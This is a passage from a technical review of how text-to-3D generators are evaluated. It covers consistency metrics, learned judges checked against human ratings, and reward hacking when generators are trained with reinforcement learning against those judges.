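Eval3D's large lead on geometric consistency shows that it automates one narrow comparison well. The students saw colour and normals side by side and scored how well the two matched, which is almost exactly what the program calculates. They did not say which object had the better shape, and even a plain lump's colour can match its normals perfectly. Eval3D has a similar advantage on text alignment, because the students answered automatically generated questions of the same kind.

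The structural result is much weaker. Eval3D agrees with the students 69% of the time, only 0.3 points more than GPT-4V and about 5 more than CLIP similarity. For the structural and semantic scores, the students answered yes or no, and the researchers chose the cut-off that gave each metric its highest agreement. This inflates every metric's agreement, since even a useless metric can match whichever answer is more common. Eval3D's structural score is a modest success at the task for which people most want an automatic check.

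### How the generators rank

The next table combines Duggal and colleagues' scores with Fei and colleagues' hand counts. Higher is better for every measure except the Janus rate. The two teams used different prompts and separate runs, so small differences mean little.

| System | Janus rate, by hand | Structural | Semantic | Geometric | Text alignment | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVDream | 0 | 81.1 | 74.3 | 85.8 | 67.7 | 82.5 |
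| TextMesh | 58 | 69.6 | 74.1 | 83.1 | 43.2 | 18.9 |
| DreamFusion | 69 | 77.6 | 67.1 | 88.3 | 50.8 | 24.2 |
| Magic3D | 69 | 79.3 | 61.5 | 94.1 | 64.2 | 51.2 |
| ProlificDreamer | 78 | 75.1 | 59.5 | 77.1 | 76.9 | 60.6 |
| Gaussian splatting | – | 81.8 | 84.8 | 67.9 | 66.7 | 62.3 |

ProlificDreamer, which earlier evaluations had rated highly, has the best text alignment in Eval3D but ranks last or second to last on all three consistency measures. The Gaussian splatting system, which builds objects from many small soft blobs, has the noisiest geometry but the best semantic and structural scores.

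The structural score agrees poorly with the hand counts. MVDream beats Magic3D by less than two points, although the hand counts found 0 faulty objects out of 100 for MVDream and 69 for Magic3D. TextMesh has the lowest structural score but fewer Janus cases than DreamFusion, Magic3D or ProlificDreamer. The score evidently depends on much besides repeated faces, perhaps including blurry textures that Stable-Zero123 doesn't reproduce.

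All of these systems use score distillation. The ranking says nothing about feed-forward generators such as TRELLIS, whose faults may differ.

### Known failure cases

Eval3D reports several failures of its own measures. In one, ProlificDreamer made a corgi with intersecting heads. Annotators called it implausible, but its semantic score was 82.8%, slightly higher than the 81.2% for MVDream's acceptable corgi. The faulty region was a thin strip with few vertices, so it barely affected the score. Structural consistency ranked the two correctly, giving ProlificDreamer's corgi 73.3% and MVDream's 84.1%.

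The semantic score can also produce false alarms. When a part such as a nose is partly hidden from some cameras, its features can change even though the object is fine. Noisy Gaussian textures may be unlike anything in DINOv2's training data, which makes the features it extracts hard to interpret. Stable-Zero123 has trouble with confusing input renders, and one such render of a many-headed cat led to inconsistent predictions. Taking the better of two inputs reduces this problem but makes the score more lenient.

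Eval3D also lacks a reference score. Duggal and colleagues show on their project page that DINO features stay consistent on existing models from Objaverse, a public collection of 3D objects. This is reassuring, but we would need scores for a large set of such models to know how close to 100% a correct object normally gets.

### Why a consistent object can still be wrong

A generator could do well on most of these checks by answering every prompt with a matt grey ball, lit from the camera. All views would be identical, so A-LPIPS would be zero, its best possible value. A person would count no extra faces. Depth Anything would probably recognise a ball from the shading, Stable-Zero123 would probably predict more views of a ball, and the DINOv2 features should vary little. COLMAP would fail because a plain ball has no points to match, but adding irregular speckles would fix that. Only pose entropy,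 text alignment and perhaps aesthetics would count against the ball.

Duggal and colleagues suspect that Magic3D and DreamFusion do well on geometric consistency because they make simpler, more convex shapes. For the prompt "A squirrel dressed like Henry VIII king of England", DreamFusion's blurry object had the best structural score of four systems, 84.8%, but an aesthetics score of 1.4%.

A detailed object can also be consistent but wrong. Asked for a Michelangelo-style statue of a dog reading news on a phone, MVDream produced a human figure. Among the four systems' outputs, it scored highest on semantic consistency (80.0%) and aesthetics (88.1%). Its low text alignment score (16.7%) reflected the mistake, but a simple average of the five scores would give it 71.2%, close to ProlificDreamer's statue at 72.4% and well above DreamFusion's at 58.2%. Developers should therefore treat text alignment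 as a requirement that other scores can't offset.

Accurate estimates from a correct object's colours and from its shape should agree, because both describe the same thing. Consistency is therefore necessary, but it isn't sufficient, since the estimates can also agree on a ball or the wrong animal. The check also depends on the networks' accuracy, and a correct object loses points if Depth Anything mistakes a printed picture for relief.

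### Optimising for consistency

Duggal and colleagues suggest using the consistency maps to refine generated geometry, which would turn a measurement into a target. For the waffle, an optimiser can remove the mismatch by carving the grid into the surface or by erasing the painted grid. Both raise geometric consistency, but erasing the paint is probably easier because it only requires changing colours. Optimising this score alone would then favour bland objects with smooth surfaces.

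The other measures also have shortcuts. Semantic consistency rises if every part of the object looks alike, and structural consistency rises as the object gets closer to what Stable-Zero123 predicts, even where the prediction is wrong. An optimiser with full control over the texture might find patterns that mislead the networks but look meaningless to a person, as happened with CLIP. The closest evidence is the over-optimisation in *Nabla-R2D3*, whose reward also relied on estimated surface directions.

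Adding a text-alignment term would lower the score for erasing the grid, at least if one of the questions mentions the grid. Developers could also optimise with one depth estimator and evaluate with another, then count faces by hand on a sample of objects. Selecting the best of several finished objects optimises the metric less strongly than gradient steps do, but selection by geometric consistency would still favour the smoothest candidate. A chair with one short leg can pass every consistency check because its renders match its shape exactly, so finding that fault requires a physical simulation.

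## Automatic judges tested against human ratings

Consistency checks can show that an object's colours match its shape, but not that people would accept it as a squirrel. Asking people about every object is slow, so researchers collect human ratings once and look for an automatic judge that reproduces them. The ratings are a closer proxy for the target T than CLIP similarity is, but they are still imperfect because people can only rate what they can see.

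### Judges made from existing models

*T3Bench* (He, Bai and colleagues, 2023) contains 300 prompts describing single objects, single objects with surroundings, or groups of objects. Experts rated the results of seven text-to-3D systems on 30% of the prompts, scoring each object from 1 to 5 for quality and again for its match with the prompt. The 630 objects received 1,260 scores, one per object for each property, so the scores can't be used to measure how closely two experts would agree.

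The T3Bench quality judge scales each object to fit a standard cube and renders it from 161 points on a surrounding sphere. ImageReward, a network trained on people's preferences between images, scores each render against the prompt. The program tries five focal lengths at each point and keeps the best score. It then replaces each score s_i with the average of itself and its neighbours N(i):

s_i ← (s_i + Σ_{j in N(i)} s_j) / (|N(i)| + 1)

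After three rounds, the highest value on the sphere becomes the object's score.

This smoothing probably exposes only part of the Janus problem. He and colleagues argue that it exposes the problem because many views of an affected object are wrong, but the score uses only the best region, and views from the opposite side never enter that region's average. With 161 points, neighbours are about 17° apart, so three rounds of smoothing mix in views from roughly 50° away at most. A second face on the back of a dog's head therefore lowers the score only if it also spoils the views near the front.

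To measure how well an object matches its prompt, a captioning network describes 12 views of it, and GPT-4 merges the captions and grades how much of the prompt they cover. GPT-4's instructions are not to penalise anything extra. This is sensible when a rubber duck has a red beak that the prompt didn't mention, but the same rule applies to a second face, which is a defect in the geometry.

GPTEval3D, the method from Wu and colleagues' GPT-4V paper, shows GPT-4V renders of two objects made for the same prompt and has it pick the better one on each of five criteria. The Elo formula, which comes from chess, converts the wins into a rating for each generator. The benchmark has 110 prompts, 13 generators and 1,430 objects, with human preferences for 234 pairs. The method needs no training, but *3DGen-Bench* argues that nobody outside OpenAI can inspect GPT-4V for biases.

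### Judges trained on ratings

3DGen-Bench collected far more human data. It used 510 text prompts and 510 image prompts to generate 11,220 objects, and 47 paid annotators compared pairs and scored single objects. The five criteria were plausible geometry, geometric detail, texture quality, the fit between geometry and texture, and the match with the prompt. After cleaning, 56,100 scores and 68,400 votes on 13,680 pairs remained.

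The main judge, 3DGen-Score, is a modified CLIP that receives four colour renders and four normal maps together. It estimates plausibility by how similar the normal maps are to the prompt, and the fit between geometry and texture by how similar the normal maps are to the colour renders. Training adjusts the network until the object that annotators preferred tends to score higher. A second judge, 3DGen-Eval, is a fine-tuned version of LLaVA, a vision-language model, and also gives reasons in words.

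*Benchmarking and Learning Multi-Dimensional Quality Evaluator for Text-to-3D Generation* (2024) criticises T3Bench and GPTEval3D for narrow prompts and for lacking absolute scores on several dimensions. Its dataset, MATE-3D, has 1,280 objects from eight generators, which implies 160 prompts, with scores for alignment, geometry, texture and overall quality. Its judge, HyperScore, scores all four dimensions using a hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of another network.

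*Towards Fine-Grained Text-to-3D Quality Assessment* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents T23D-CompBench. Its 360 prompts cover 30 combinations of features, such as a long description of several spatially related objects in an imaginative style. Ten generators, including the commercial Tripo 2.5 and Meshy 5, produced 3,600 meshes. At least three people rated each mesh on twelve dimensions, giving 129,600 ratings.

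Rank2Score, a judge developed by Cui and colleagues, compares CLIP features with learned descriptions of quality levels. They train it first on pairs, moving from easy to hard ones, and then on average human scores. The order matters because, they observe, judges trained on pairs can handle large differences in quality but usually fail on small ones. They report that Rank2Score outperformed existing metrics on four benchmarks.

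Zhang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *Hi3DEval*, replaced most of the human raters with language models. They took the prompts from 3DGen-Bench and assembled 15,300 objects from 30 generation methods. Several commercial models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored a sample of these objects from images or rotating videos and then reviewed their own scores, at a cost of about $0.15 per object. The team checked the models' scores against human scores for 1,210 objects from 3DGen-Bench. Eight doctoral students also rated the materials of 86 objects and the shapes of 159 parts. The resulting judge is a video network that predicts the scores from 16 frames of the rotating object.

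### A judge that ranks generators but not objects

Three correlation measures are common, and all of them run from −1 to 1. Pearson's correlation is high when judge and people's scores lie close to a straight line. Spearman's ρ is Pearson's correlation applied to ranks, so only the order counts. Kendall's τ looks at every pair of items. If the judge and the people order C pairs the same way and D pairs the opposite way, with no ties, then

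τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

All three depend heavily on which items enter the calculation. In this invented example, generators A, B and C each make two objects:

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Judge | 7 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 |

The judge and the human raters both give the generators average scores of 8, 5 and 2, so Kendall's τ across generators is 1. Across all six objects, Spearman's ρ is 0.83, Pearson's correlation is 0.71 and Kendall's τ is 0.60, which would look respectable in a paper. But within each generator, the judge gives the higher score to the object that humans rated lower.

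Such a judge could rank generators correctly, but it would harm a user choosing between two chairs from the same generator. It would also be a bad training signal, because training can rely on score differences between several outputs from one generator for the same prompt, as in *OuroReward*.

Pairwise measures test individual choices more directly. 3DGen-Bench uses

agreement = average of p·q + (1 − p)·(1 − q)

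where p is the judge's probability that the left object wins, and q is 1 if annotators chose it, 0 if they chose the other and 0.5 for a tie. Hi3DEval reports pairwise accuracy instead.

The table shows the benchmarks' sizes and how closely their judges agree with people. Agreement figures can be compared only within a column. The Spearman column covers T3Bench's quality scores, and the last two columns are averages over five criteria for text-to-3D objects. A dash marks a missing figure.

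| Benchmark (judge) | Prompts | Objects | Human ratings | Dimensions | Spearman's ρ, T3Bench | Agreement, 3DGen-Bench | Accuracy, Hi3DEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | – | – | – | – | 0.638 | 0.661 | 0.580 |
| T3Bench | 300 | 630 rated | 1,260 scores | 2 | 0.784 | – | 0.648 |
| GPTEval3D | 110 | 1,430 | 234 pairs | 5 | – | 0.677 | 0.674 |
| 3DGen-Bench (3DGen-Score) | 1,020 | 11,220 | 68,400 votes, 56,100 scores | 5 | – | 0.725 | – |
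| MATE-3D (HyperScore) | 160 | 1,280 | – | 4 | – | – | – |
| T23D-CompBench (Rank2Score) | 360 | 3,600 | 129,600 scores | 12 | – | – | – |
| Hi3DEval | 1,020 | 15,300 | 1,210 objects, 86 materials, 159 parts | 5 for objects, 2 for parts, 4 for materials | – | – | 0.746 |

On the match with the prompt, T3Bench's judge reached a Spearman correlation of 0.780, again compared with 0.638 for CLIP.

Scores in the two columns aren't directly comparable. CLIP gets 0.661 in one and 0.580 in the other, although both tests draw on votes from the same annotators. The tests use different formulas, sampled pairs and numbers of views. Even within the 3DGen-Bench column, GPTEval3D's result comes from a smaller sample of 40 objects, because calls to GPT-4V were limited.

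Much of T3Bench's gain over CLIP comes from scoring each object from multiple views. CLIP similarity on a single view had a correlation of 0.638 with human quality scores. Applying CLIP to all the views and smoothing the results raised the correlation to 0.749, and replacing CLIP with ImageReward added only another 0.035.

### What the agreement figures measure

The formula in 3DGen-Bench rewards confidence as well as correct choices, so a judge that always favours the right object, but with a probability of only 0.51, scores about 0.51. 3DGen-Bench converted the older metrics' raw scores into probabilities with a softmax function, which turns a score difference of 0.02 into a probability of 0.505. HPSv2.1, an image-preference model, averaged 0.505, but its ranking of the nine text-to-3D generators had an average τ of 0.478 with the human ranking. Its low pairwise figure may only reflect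 how close together its raw scores are, rather than guessing.

A more serious problem is that each pair in 3DGen-Bench comes from two different generators. Suppose a judge ignored the objects and always chose the generator with the higher human Elo rating. Under the Elo formula, a lead of d points corresponds to an expected win share of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

with ties counting as half a win. Averaged over the 36 possible pairs of text-to-3D generators, the published ratings imply an agreement of about 0.69 for plausible geometry and 0.74 for texture quality. 3DGen-Score reached 0.729 and 0.760, GPTEval3D 0.660 and 0.699, and CLIP 0.666 and 0.684.

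The estimate is rough because it uses ratings based on the annotators' own votes, and because the agreement formula understates the accuracy of a cautious judge. It also doesn't show that 3DGen-Score works by recognising generators. But a judge could achieve most of the best published agreement even if it couldn't tell a good chair from a bad one by the same generator. The Hi3DEval test samples its pairs from the same annotations, and T3Bench pools objects from seven systems, so neither separately measures how well a judge compares objects from the same generator.

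The rankings of generators are also coarse, because with nine generators, reversing one pair changes τ by 0.056. The gap between 3DGen-Score's average of 0.711 and CLIP's 0.635 is therefore equivalent to reversing fewer than two pairs per criterion on average, and on plausible geometry both score 0.667.

Tests on new data are somewhat more encouraging. On pairs involving InstantMesh, an image-to-3D generator that was not in the training data, 3DGen-Score's agreement with human ratings was 0.780, compared with 0.763 for GPTEval3D and 0.698 for CLIP. On an outside dataset, 3DGen-Score reached 0.716 and CLIP 0.671, but with only 120 pairs the gap could be due to chance. 3DGen-Eval fell to 0.576 on the same dataset. The dataset had no normal maps, so the team estimated them from the colour images, which may have lowered the agreement of both 3DGen-Score and 3DGen-Eval.

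### Geometry and texture

The most recent evidence is indirect. *OuroReward* (2026) trains generators on separate learned scores for alignment, geometry, texture and overall quality. When training optimised the average of these scores, the geometry and texture scores moved in opposite directions for a growing share of validation samples. This suggests that the geometry score doesn't simply duplicate the texture score, but not that it is accurate.

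Older studies tested general vision-language models directly, with conflicting results. In Duggal and colleagues' study, GPT-4V agreed with students far more often on aesthetics than on whether colour and geometry matched. In the 3DGen-Bench study, GPTEval3D ranked nine generators and ordered 34 of the 36 pairs correctly for texture quality (τ = 0.889), but 27 for each of the two geometry criteria (τ = 0.500). The gap was much smaller for individual pairs of objects, where it scored 0.699 for texture and about 0.66 for geometry.

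Zhang, Zhuo and colleagues ran GPTEval3D with the newer GPT-4o instead of GPT-4V and found that it was no more accurate on texture than on geometry. Its accuracy was 0.677 for texture quality, 0.690 for plausible geometry and 0.689 for geometric detail. The better model may explain the change, but the tests also used different pairs and formulas. The results don't show that vision-language models can't judge geometry, or that GPT-4o has solved the problem.

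Normal maps probably help automatic judges assess geometry. MV-LLaVA receives only colour renders and was trained on GPT-4V's labels. Its τ for plausible geometry was −0.278, meaning it ordered more pairs of generators contrary to the human ratings than in line with them. 3DGen-Eval starts from the same model but was trained on normal maps and human labels, and its τ was 0.722. Because 3DGen-Eval changed both the inputs and the labels, we can't tell how much each contributed.

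Hi3DEval also measures how far the language models' scores were from human ones. The average absolute difference was 0.838 points for GPT-4.1, 1.020 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.100 for Claude 3.7 and 0.702 for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The full labelling process reduced the difference to 0.257. For one teapot, people gave the geometry 7.5, GPT-4.1 gave it 5.0 and the full process gave it 7.3.

Some of this improvement may come from calibration rather than better perception. The instructions show examples of human scores beside typical model scores, which can lead a model to score more generously. A judge that always scores 2.5 points too low has a large error but ranks objects perfectly, and correcting the offset would not help it find faults. But removing the physical plausibility check raised the error from 0.257 to 0.568, and removing the self-review raised it to 0.476, so the process does more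 than raise the scores.

### Scoring parts instead of whole objects

A single score for an object can hide a small but serious fault, such as the intersecting heads on the corgi from Duggal and colleagues. Hi3DEval addresses this by scoring each part separately for plausible geometry and geometric detail.

The part scorer works directly on the mesh. A network called PartField assigns each face 448 numbers that describe the local shape, and the program groups similar faces into parts. The scoring network then combines information about each part and the whole object, because a normal leg is still a fault if it is attached to a cat's back. The published examples show low scores on a frog's distorted body and a cat's extra limbs.

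GPT estimates the number of parts from the prompt, and a person checks it. For "a potted cactus", the three parts are the pot, soil and cactus. But the count is based on the correct object described in the prompt, so it is too low for a cat generated with an extra leg, and the grouping may merge the extra leg with a good one.

The evidence for the part scorer consists mostly of pictures. On 493 test parts, its average error was 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1. Language models produced nearly all the part labels, so this error mainly measures how closely the scorer agrees with those models. The error is also hard to interpret without knowing how much the labels vary, because always predicting the average score would give a low error if most parts get similar scores.

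### What the raters could see

The annotators for 3DGen-Bench watched three videos of each object rotating through 360°, one in colour, one without texture and one showing surface normals. This is better than showing them a few coloured pictures, because relief that is only painted on disappears in the textureless video, and a second face comes into view as the object turns.

The annotators had little time for each judgment. At $6 an hour, the total cost of about $4,700 covers some 780 hours of work. They produced around 239,000 raw votes and scores in that time, which is about 12 seconds each, or a minute to compare two objects on all five criteria.

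Surprisingly, Magic3D had the highest Elo rating from human raters for plausible geometry, 1144, ahead of MVDream at 1108. The definition of this criterion lists the Janus problem as a fault, and Magic3D had done far worse than MVDream in Fei and colleagues' hand counts of repeated faces. A 36-point lead corresponds to winning only 55% of comparisons, and many of the prompts describe vehicles, food or furniture, which have no faces to repeat. Still, the result suggests that human ratings of plausible geometry can't replace counts of repeated faces.

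Hi3DEval's automatic judge reverses the order of MVDream and Magic3D, giving them 4.41 and 2.90 respectively for plausible geometry on a scale that runs to 9. Across the six text-to-3D generators that appear on both leaderboards, the two rankings for this criterion have a τ of only 0.2, although the prompts are the same. One leaderboard uses votes on pairs and the other uses predicted scores, which may account for some of the disagreement. The automatic judge judged 77% of the pairs correctly on this criterion, so a judge can do well on pairs and still produce a different leaderboard.

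Raters see only the outside of an object, so even careful ones will give a solid vase and one with a sealed cavity the same ratings on average. A judge trained on those ratings will learn to score the two equally, and more ratings will reinforce this.

T3Bench's scores also don't reflect size, because it scales every object to the same cube before rendering it. A chair 3 centimetres tall gets the same score as the same chair at normal height. This hardly matters for a game, since a designer can resize the chair, but the wrong size can make a printed replacement part useless.

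The part scorer in Hi3DEval takes the mesh as input, so it could in principle respond to hidden surfaces. But the language models that produce its labels are instructed to assess colour renders and normal maps, so the labels contain no information about the inside of the object.

Balance is harder to classify, since a rater may notice that a statue leans too far. Hi3DEval includes physical feasibility in its definition of plausible geometry, but its instructions ask whether parts are in the right place and whether materials look realistic. The objects rotate without a floor beneath them, so raters can easily miss a slightly short leg.

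## Reinforcement learning against learned judges

Developers can also use an automatic judge as a reward model, and training can exploit the judge's errors. Researchers in this area use the term reward hacking for this behavior in both rival systems and their own.

### Adding a reward to score distillation

The most direct method adds the judge's score to the SDS loss, as Ye, Liu and colleagues did in *DreamReward* (2024). To build the judge, they used MVDream to generate 4 to 10 objects for each of 2,530 prompts. Annotators scored each object from 1 to 6 for its match with the prompt, overall quality and consistency between views. Ranking the objects by average score gave about 25,000 comparisons, which the team used to fine-tune ImageReward into a new judge, Reward3D, that scores four views of an object together.

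The loss for a single object is then

L(θ) = L_SDS(θ) − λ · r(x̂, y, c)

where r is the Reward3D score, x̂ is the diffusion model's guess at the clean pictures, and λ sets the strength of the reward. The gradient is

∇L = E[ w(t) · (ε̂ − λ · ∂r/∂x − ε) · ∂x/∂θ ]

Each step still moves the render towards a likely picture, but the new term also pushes every pixel towards a higher reward. DreamReward leaves the reward out at high noise levels, presumably because x̂ is still too vague to judge. The weight λ grows during the run. For the last 200 steps, the program switches off the SDS loss and optimises only the reward, much as Dream Fields optimised CLIP similarity.

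Bai and colleagues show what the SDS term contributes. Suppose the reward defines a probability distribution over pictures,

p_r(x) ∝ exp(r(x, y))

Raising the average reward is then the same as lowering the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p_r, up to a constant. Under p_r, an absurd picture with a high score is very probable. The SDS loss counteracts this by favouring pictures to which the image model assigns high probability. The last 200 steps of DreamReward lack that protection. Bai and colleagues warn that relying on a reward alone can reduce visual fidelity if the reward doesn't match what makes a 3D object realistic.

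On 110 prompts, the average Reward3D score rose from 0.246 for plain MVDream to 2.594 for DreamReward. That rise is larger than the range across the five older systems in the comparison, which scored between −1.597 and 0.246. The average ImageReward score also rose, from −0.541 to 1.833, but it is not an independent check because Reward3D started as a copy of ImageReward.

The reward improved people's ratings of prompt match and quality, but not of consistency between views, the rating most closely related to shape. In a survey of 30 participants, the average rating for prompt match rose from 3.88 for MVDream to 4.88 for DreamReward, and the rating for quality rose from 4.40 to 5.03. The change in consistency, from 5.38 to 5.30, was negligible.

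### High scores and poor geometry

Leng, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Score Distillation*, compared DreamReward with their own method, PSD. They noticed visible artefacts in DreamReward's objects despite their high scores, and attribute the mismatch to reward hacking. The next table shows both methods' preference and geometry scores. PickScore, the aesthetic score and MPS are further image judges, and the last three rows are the consistency measures from Eval3D. Higher is better for every score.

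| Measure | DreamReward | PSD, trained on HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 1.78 | 0.12 |
| PickScore | 21.40 | 20.99 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.15 | 5.92 |
| MPS | 10.19 | 10.26 |
| Geometric consistency | 70.4 | 81.0 |
| Semantic consistency | 70.7 | 75.8 |
| Structural consistency | 82.8 | 84.7 |

DreamReward scores higher on three of the four preference judges, but its geometric consistency is more than 10 points lower, meaning that the colours and shape of its objects agree less. A developer who saw only the first three rows would choose DreamReward.

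The comparison has two weaknesses besides coming from a competitor. It has no geometry scores for plain MVDream, so it doesn't show how much the reward changed the geometry. Duggal and colleagues measured 85.8% geometric consistency for MVDream in a separate run, which suggests that both reward-trained systems may have lost some consistency, though the prompts and settings differed. The two systems in the table also used different rewards. Leng and colleagues trained another version of PSD on Reward3D, and its preference scores slightly exceeded DreamReward's, but their geometry comparison covers only the HPSv2.1 version. The better geometry could therefore come from the reward model rather than the method.

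Leng and colleagues blame the way the reward reaches the object. Reward models learn from clean images, while score distillation works with noisy ones, so the judge's pixel-by-pixel gradient can conflict with the direction from the diffusion model and leave floating fragments. Their explanation is plausible, and the fragments resemble the fog and specks that appeared when Dream Fields optimised CLIP without safeguards.

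### Using the judge only to choose

DreamDPO, a method from 2025, keeps the judge's gradient out of the update. The program takes one render and adds two different samples of noise to it. The diffusion model denoises both copies, and the judge scores the two results. Marking the higher-scoring copy with + and the other with −, the update is

∇L = E[ w(t) · ((ε̂₊ − ε₊) − (ε̂₋ − ε₋)) · ∂x/∂θ ]

Each bracket is an ordinary SDS direction. The object moves towards the picture with the higher score and away from the other one. The judge is used only to choose between two pictures from the diffusion model, so an optimiser can't use the judge's gradient to find tiny pixel patterns that raise the score.

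PSD adds a similar comparison to the standard update. With ε_y and ε_0 again standing for the noise guesses with and without the prompt, the term in brackets becomes

(ε_0 − ε) + ω · (ε_y − ε_0) + β · (ε̂₊ − ε̂₋)

The program sets β so that the preference term is always less than half as large as the guidance term in the middle.

PSD also learns a negative embedding, a text vector that describes what the picture should not look like. It does use the gradient of the judge's reward to adjust this vector, but the gradient can't alter individual pixels because it changes only the text vector.

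Leng and colleagues tested these parts on 40 prompts that MVDream had handled badly. They used HPSv2.1 as the training reward and held out the other three judges.

| Version | HPSv2.1 (trained) | ImageReward | PickScore | MPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVDream | 0.20 | −0.63 | 19.22 | 8.39 |
| DreamDPO | 0.19 | −0.70 | 19.15 | 8.58 |
| PSD, preference term only | 0.20 | −0.60 | 19.28 | 8.51 |
| PSD, full method | 0.23 | −0.25 | 19.99 | 10.12 |
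| PSD, negative embedding learned four times as fast | 0.24 | −0.49 | 19.85 | 9.98 |

The preference term doesn't use the judge's gradient and is safer against reward hacking, but on its own it hardly changes any score. Nearly all the gain comes from the negative embedding, which does use the gradient. Learning the embedding faster raised the trained score a little further, but it lowered all three held-out scores and made the pictures look worse. Leng and colleagues call this reward hacking too, and they chose the slower rate to limit it.

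### Reinforcement learning on a generator

DreamReward, DreamDPO and PSD optimise one object at a time, and PSD takes one to several hours for each. Reinforcement learning instead trains the generator itself, once, over many prompts. The generator then makes each new object at its usual speed.

The best-known algorithm is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which comes from work on language models. For one prompt, the generator makes a group of objects from different random noise, and the judge scores each one. The program then compares each score r_i with the rest of its group:

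A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

If four chairs score 3.2, 3.4, 3.6 and 3.8, their values of A are about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. Training makes the sampling steps behind the higher-scoring chairs more likely and those behind the lower-scoring chairs less likely, then moves to another prompt.

A generator like TRELLIS normally follows a fixed path from the starting noise to the object, so GRPO has no probabilities to adjust. Versions of GRPO for such models therefore add randomness at each sampling step.

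GRPO doesn't need the judge's gradient, but it divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, which can amplify the judge's errors. If all the chairs in a group are equally good, their scores differ slightly only because of those errors, perhaps caused by the lighting, and the division scales these differences up to the same size as real ones. The judge's accuracy within a group therefore matters most, and the usual tests of 3D judges hardly measure it.

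DiffusionNFT, a newer alternative, adds noise to finished objects and trains the generator on them according to their rewards, which avoids storing each sampling path. AR3D-R1 trains a generator that builds objects as a sequence of tokens. According to *OuroReward*, it uses a form of GRPO with separate rewards for overall shape and local detail. Nabla-R2D3 fine-tunes a 3D diffusion model with rewards computed from 2D renders. Its shapes deteriorated when training ran too long.

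### When the gain stays with the trained judge

*OuroReward* contains the most detailed test of reward hacking in text-to-3D generation. The researchers trained two generators, TRELLIS and Tencent's Hunyuan3D-2.1, with either HyperScore or Rank2Score as the reward. The baseline reward was the average of the judge's scores for alignment, geometry, texture and overall quality. Each run lasted 150 steps, with eight objects per prompt. The researchers then generated eight objects for each of 1,000 new prompts and scored them with both judges and four others.

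The other four are CLIPScore, ImageReward, Uni3D and Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model. Unlike the rest, Uni3D measures how well points sampled from the 3D object match the text. Bold type marks the trained reward.

| Generator and training | HyperScore | Rank2Score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Uni3D | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRELLIS, no reward training | 3.466 | 3.713 | 0.208 | 0.362 | 0.254 | 6.483 |
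| GRPO on HyperScore | **3.782** | 3.696 | 0.205 | 0.364 | 0.252 | 6.479 |
| GRPO on Rank2Score | 3.463 | **4.108** | 0.206 | 0.367 | 0.250 | 6.636 |
| DiffusionNFT on Rank2Score | 3.575 | **4.253** | 0.216 | 0.483 | 0.253 | 6.781 |
| Hunyuan3D-2.1, no reward training | 3.625 | 4.151 | 0.232 | 0.519 | 0.265 | 6.897 |
| GRPO on HyperScore | **3.912** | 4.120 | 0.218 | 0.498 | 0.259 | 6.590 |
| DiffusionNFT on HyperScore | **4.183** | 4.156 | 0.234 | 0.554 | 0.267 | 6.863 |

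GRPO raised TRELLIS's Rank2Score from 3.713 to 4.108. CLIPScore fell from 0.208 to 0.206 and Uni3D from 0.254 to 0.250, while ImageReward and the Qwen score rose slightly. Most of these latter changes are small and lack error bars, so the safest reading is that little of the Rank2Score gain transferred to the other metrics.

The clearer case is Hunyuan3D-2.1, where GRPO raised HyperScore from 3.625 to 3.912 but lowered every other score, including CLIPScore, which fell from 0.232 to 0.218. The published pictures also show that for "A stool beside a wooden table", GRPO made the result match the prompt better but left the stool with fractured legs.

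In all four pairings of generator and reward, DiffusionNFT raised the trained score more than GRPO did. Yet only 2 of the 20 held-out scores fell after DiffusionNFT, compared with 13 of 20 after GRPO, so stronger optimisation of the reward doesn't explain the declines. GRPO may have been unstable in this setup and damaged the generator in ways that the reward didn't penalise. That would still be a proxy failure, but it would be evidence about the algorithm as much as about the judge.

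The team also used Uni3D as the reward for TRELLIS. The Uni3D score more than doubled, from 0.254 to 0.540. The other scores rose much less, with HyperScore going from 3.466 to 3.578, Rank2Score from 3.713 to 3.732 and the Qwen score from 6.483 to 6.501. No other run in the paper moves Uni3D above 0.28, so the 0.540 probably reflects something peculiar to Uni3D. Uni3D takes 3D points as input instead of images, but this evidently did not make its score safe to optimise.

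### Optimising one quality at a time

*OuroReward* attributes much of the problem to averaging the scores for different qualities. If texture is easier to improve than geometry, training on the average can improve texture while neglecting or damaging geometry. The paper proposes training on the qualities in sequence, in an order that keeps them from interfering with one another.

To find the order, the program makes four short trial runs of five steps, each with a single quality as the reward. It measures how similar the gradients of each pair of qualities are, and whether their scores rise and fall together. The average of the two measures gives a compatibility value E(k, l), the effect of training on quality k on quality l. The program then chooses the cycle with the highest sum,

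S = E(1, 2) + E(2, 3) + E(3, 4) + E(4, 1)

and starts with the quality that is most compatible with the rest. In the experiments, the order was overall quality, alignment, geometry, texture.

Training passes gradually from one quality to the next. The reward at any moment is

R = H · R_current + (1 − H) · R_next

where H is the headroom, roughly the distance between the current score and its maximum on a scale from 0 to 1. If the current group of objects has reached a geometry score of 0.7, H is 0.3, and the reward consists of 30% geometry and 70% texture. When H stops changing much, the next quality becomes the current one. After texture, training returns to overall quality until the end. A second component, AdaSelect, regularly chooses prompts whose scores are typical of the generator's current ability and vary enough within a group to provide a signal.

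With DiffusionNFT, TRELLIS and Rank2Score, the two components gave these results:

| Version | Rank2Score (trained) | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Uni3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the four qualities | 4.253 | 0.216 | 0.483 | 0.253 |
| Average, with AdaSelect | 4.374 | 0.221 | 0.567 | 0.258 |
| Sequence only | 4.496 | 0.230 | 0.635 | 0.262 |
| Sequence, with AdaSelect | 4.525 | 0.233 | 0.678 | 0.267 |
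| Reversed sequence, with AdaSelect | 4.361 | 0.218 | 0.501 | 0.253 |

The trained score and the held-out scores rise together, the opposite of what happens under GRPO. Separating the qualities isn't enough to produce the gain, because their order also matters. Starting with texture and ending with overall quality was worse than averaging all four scores.

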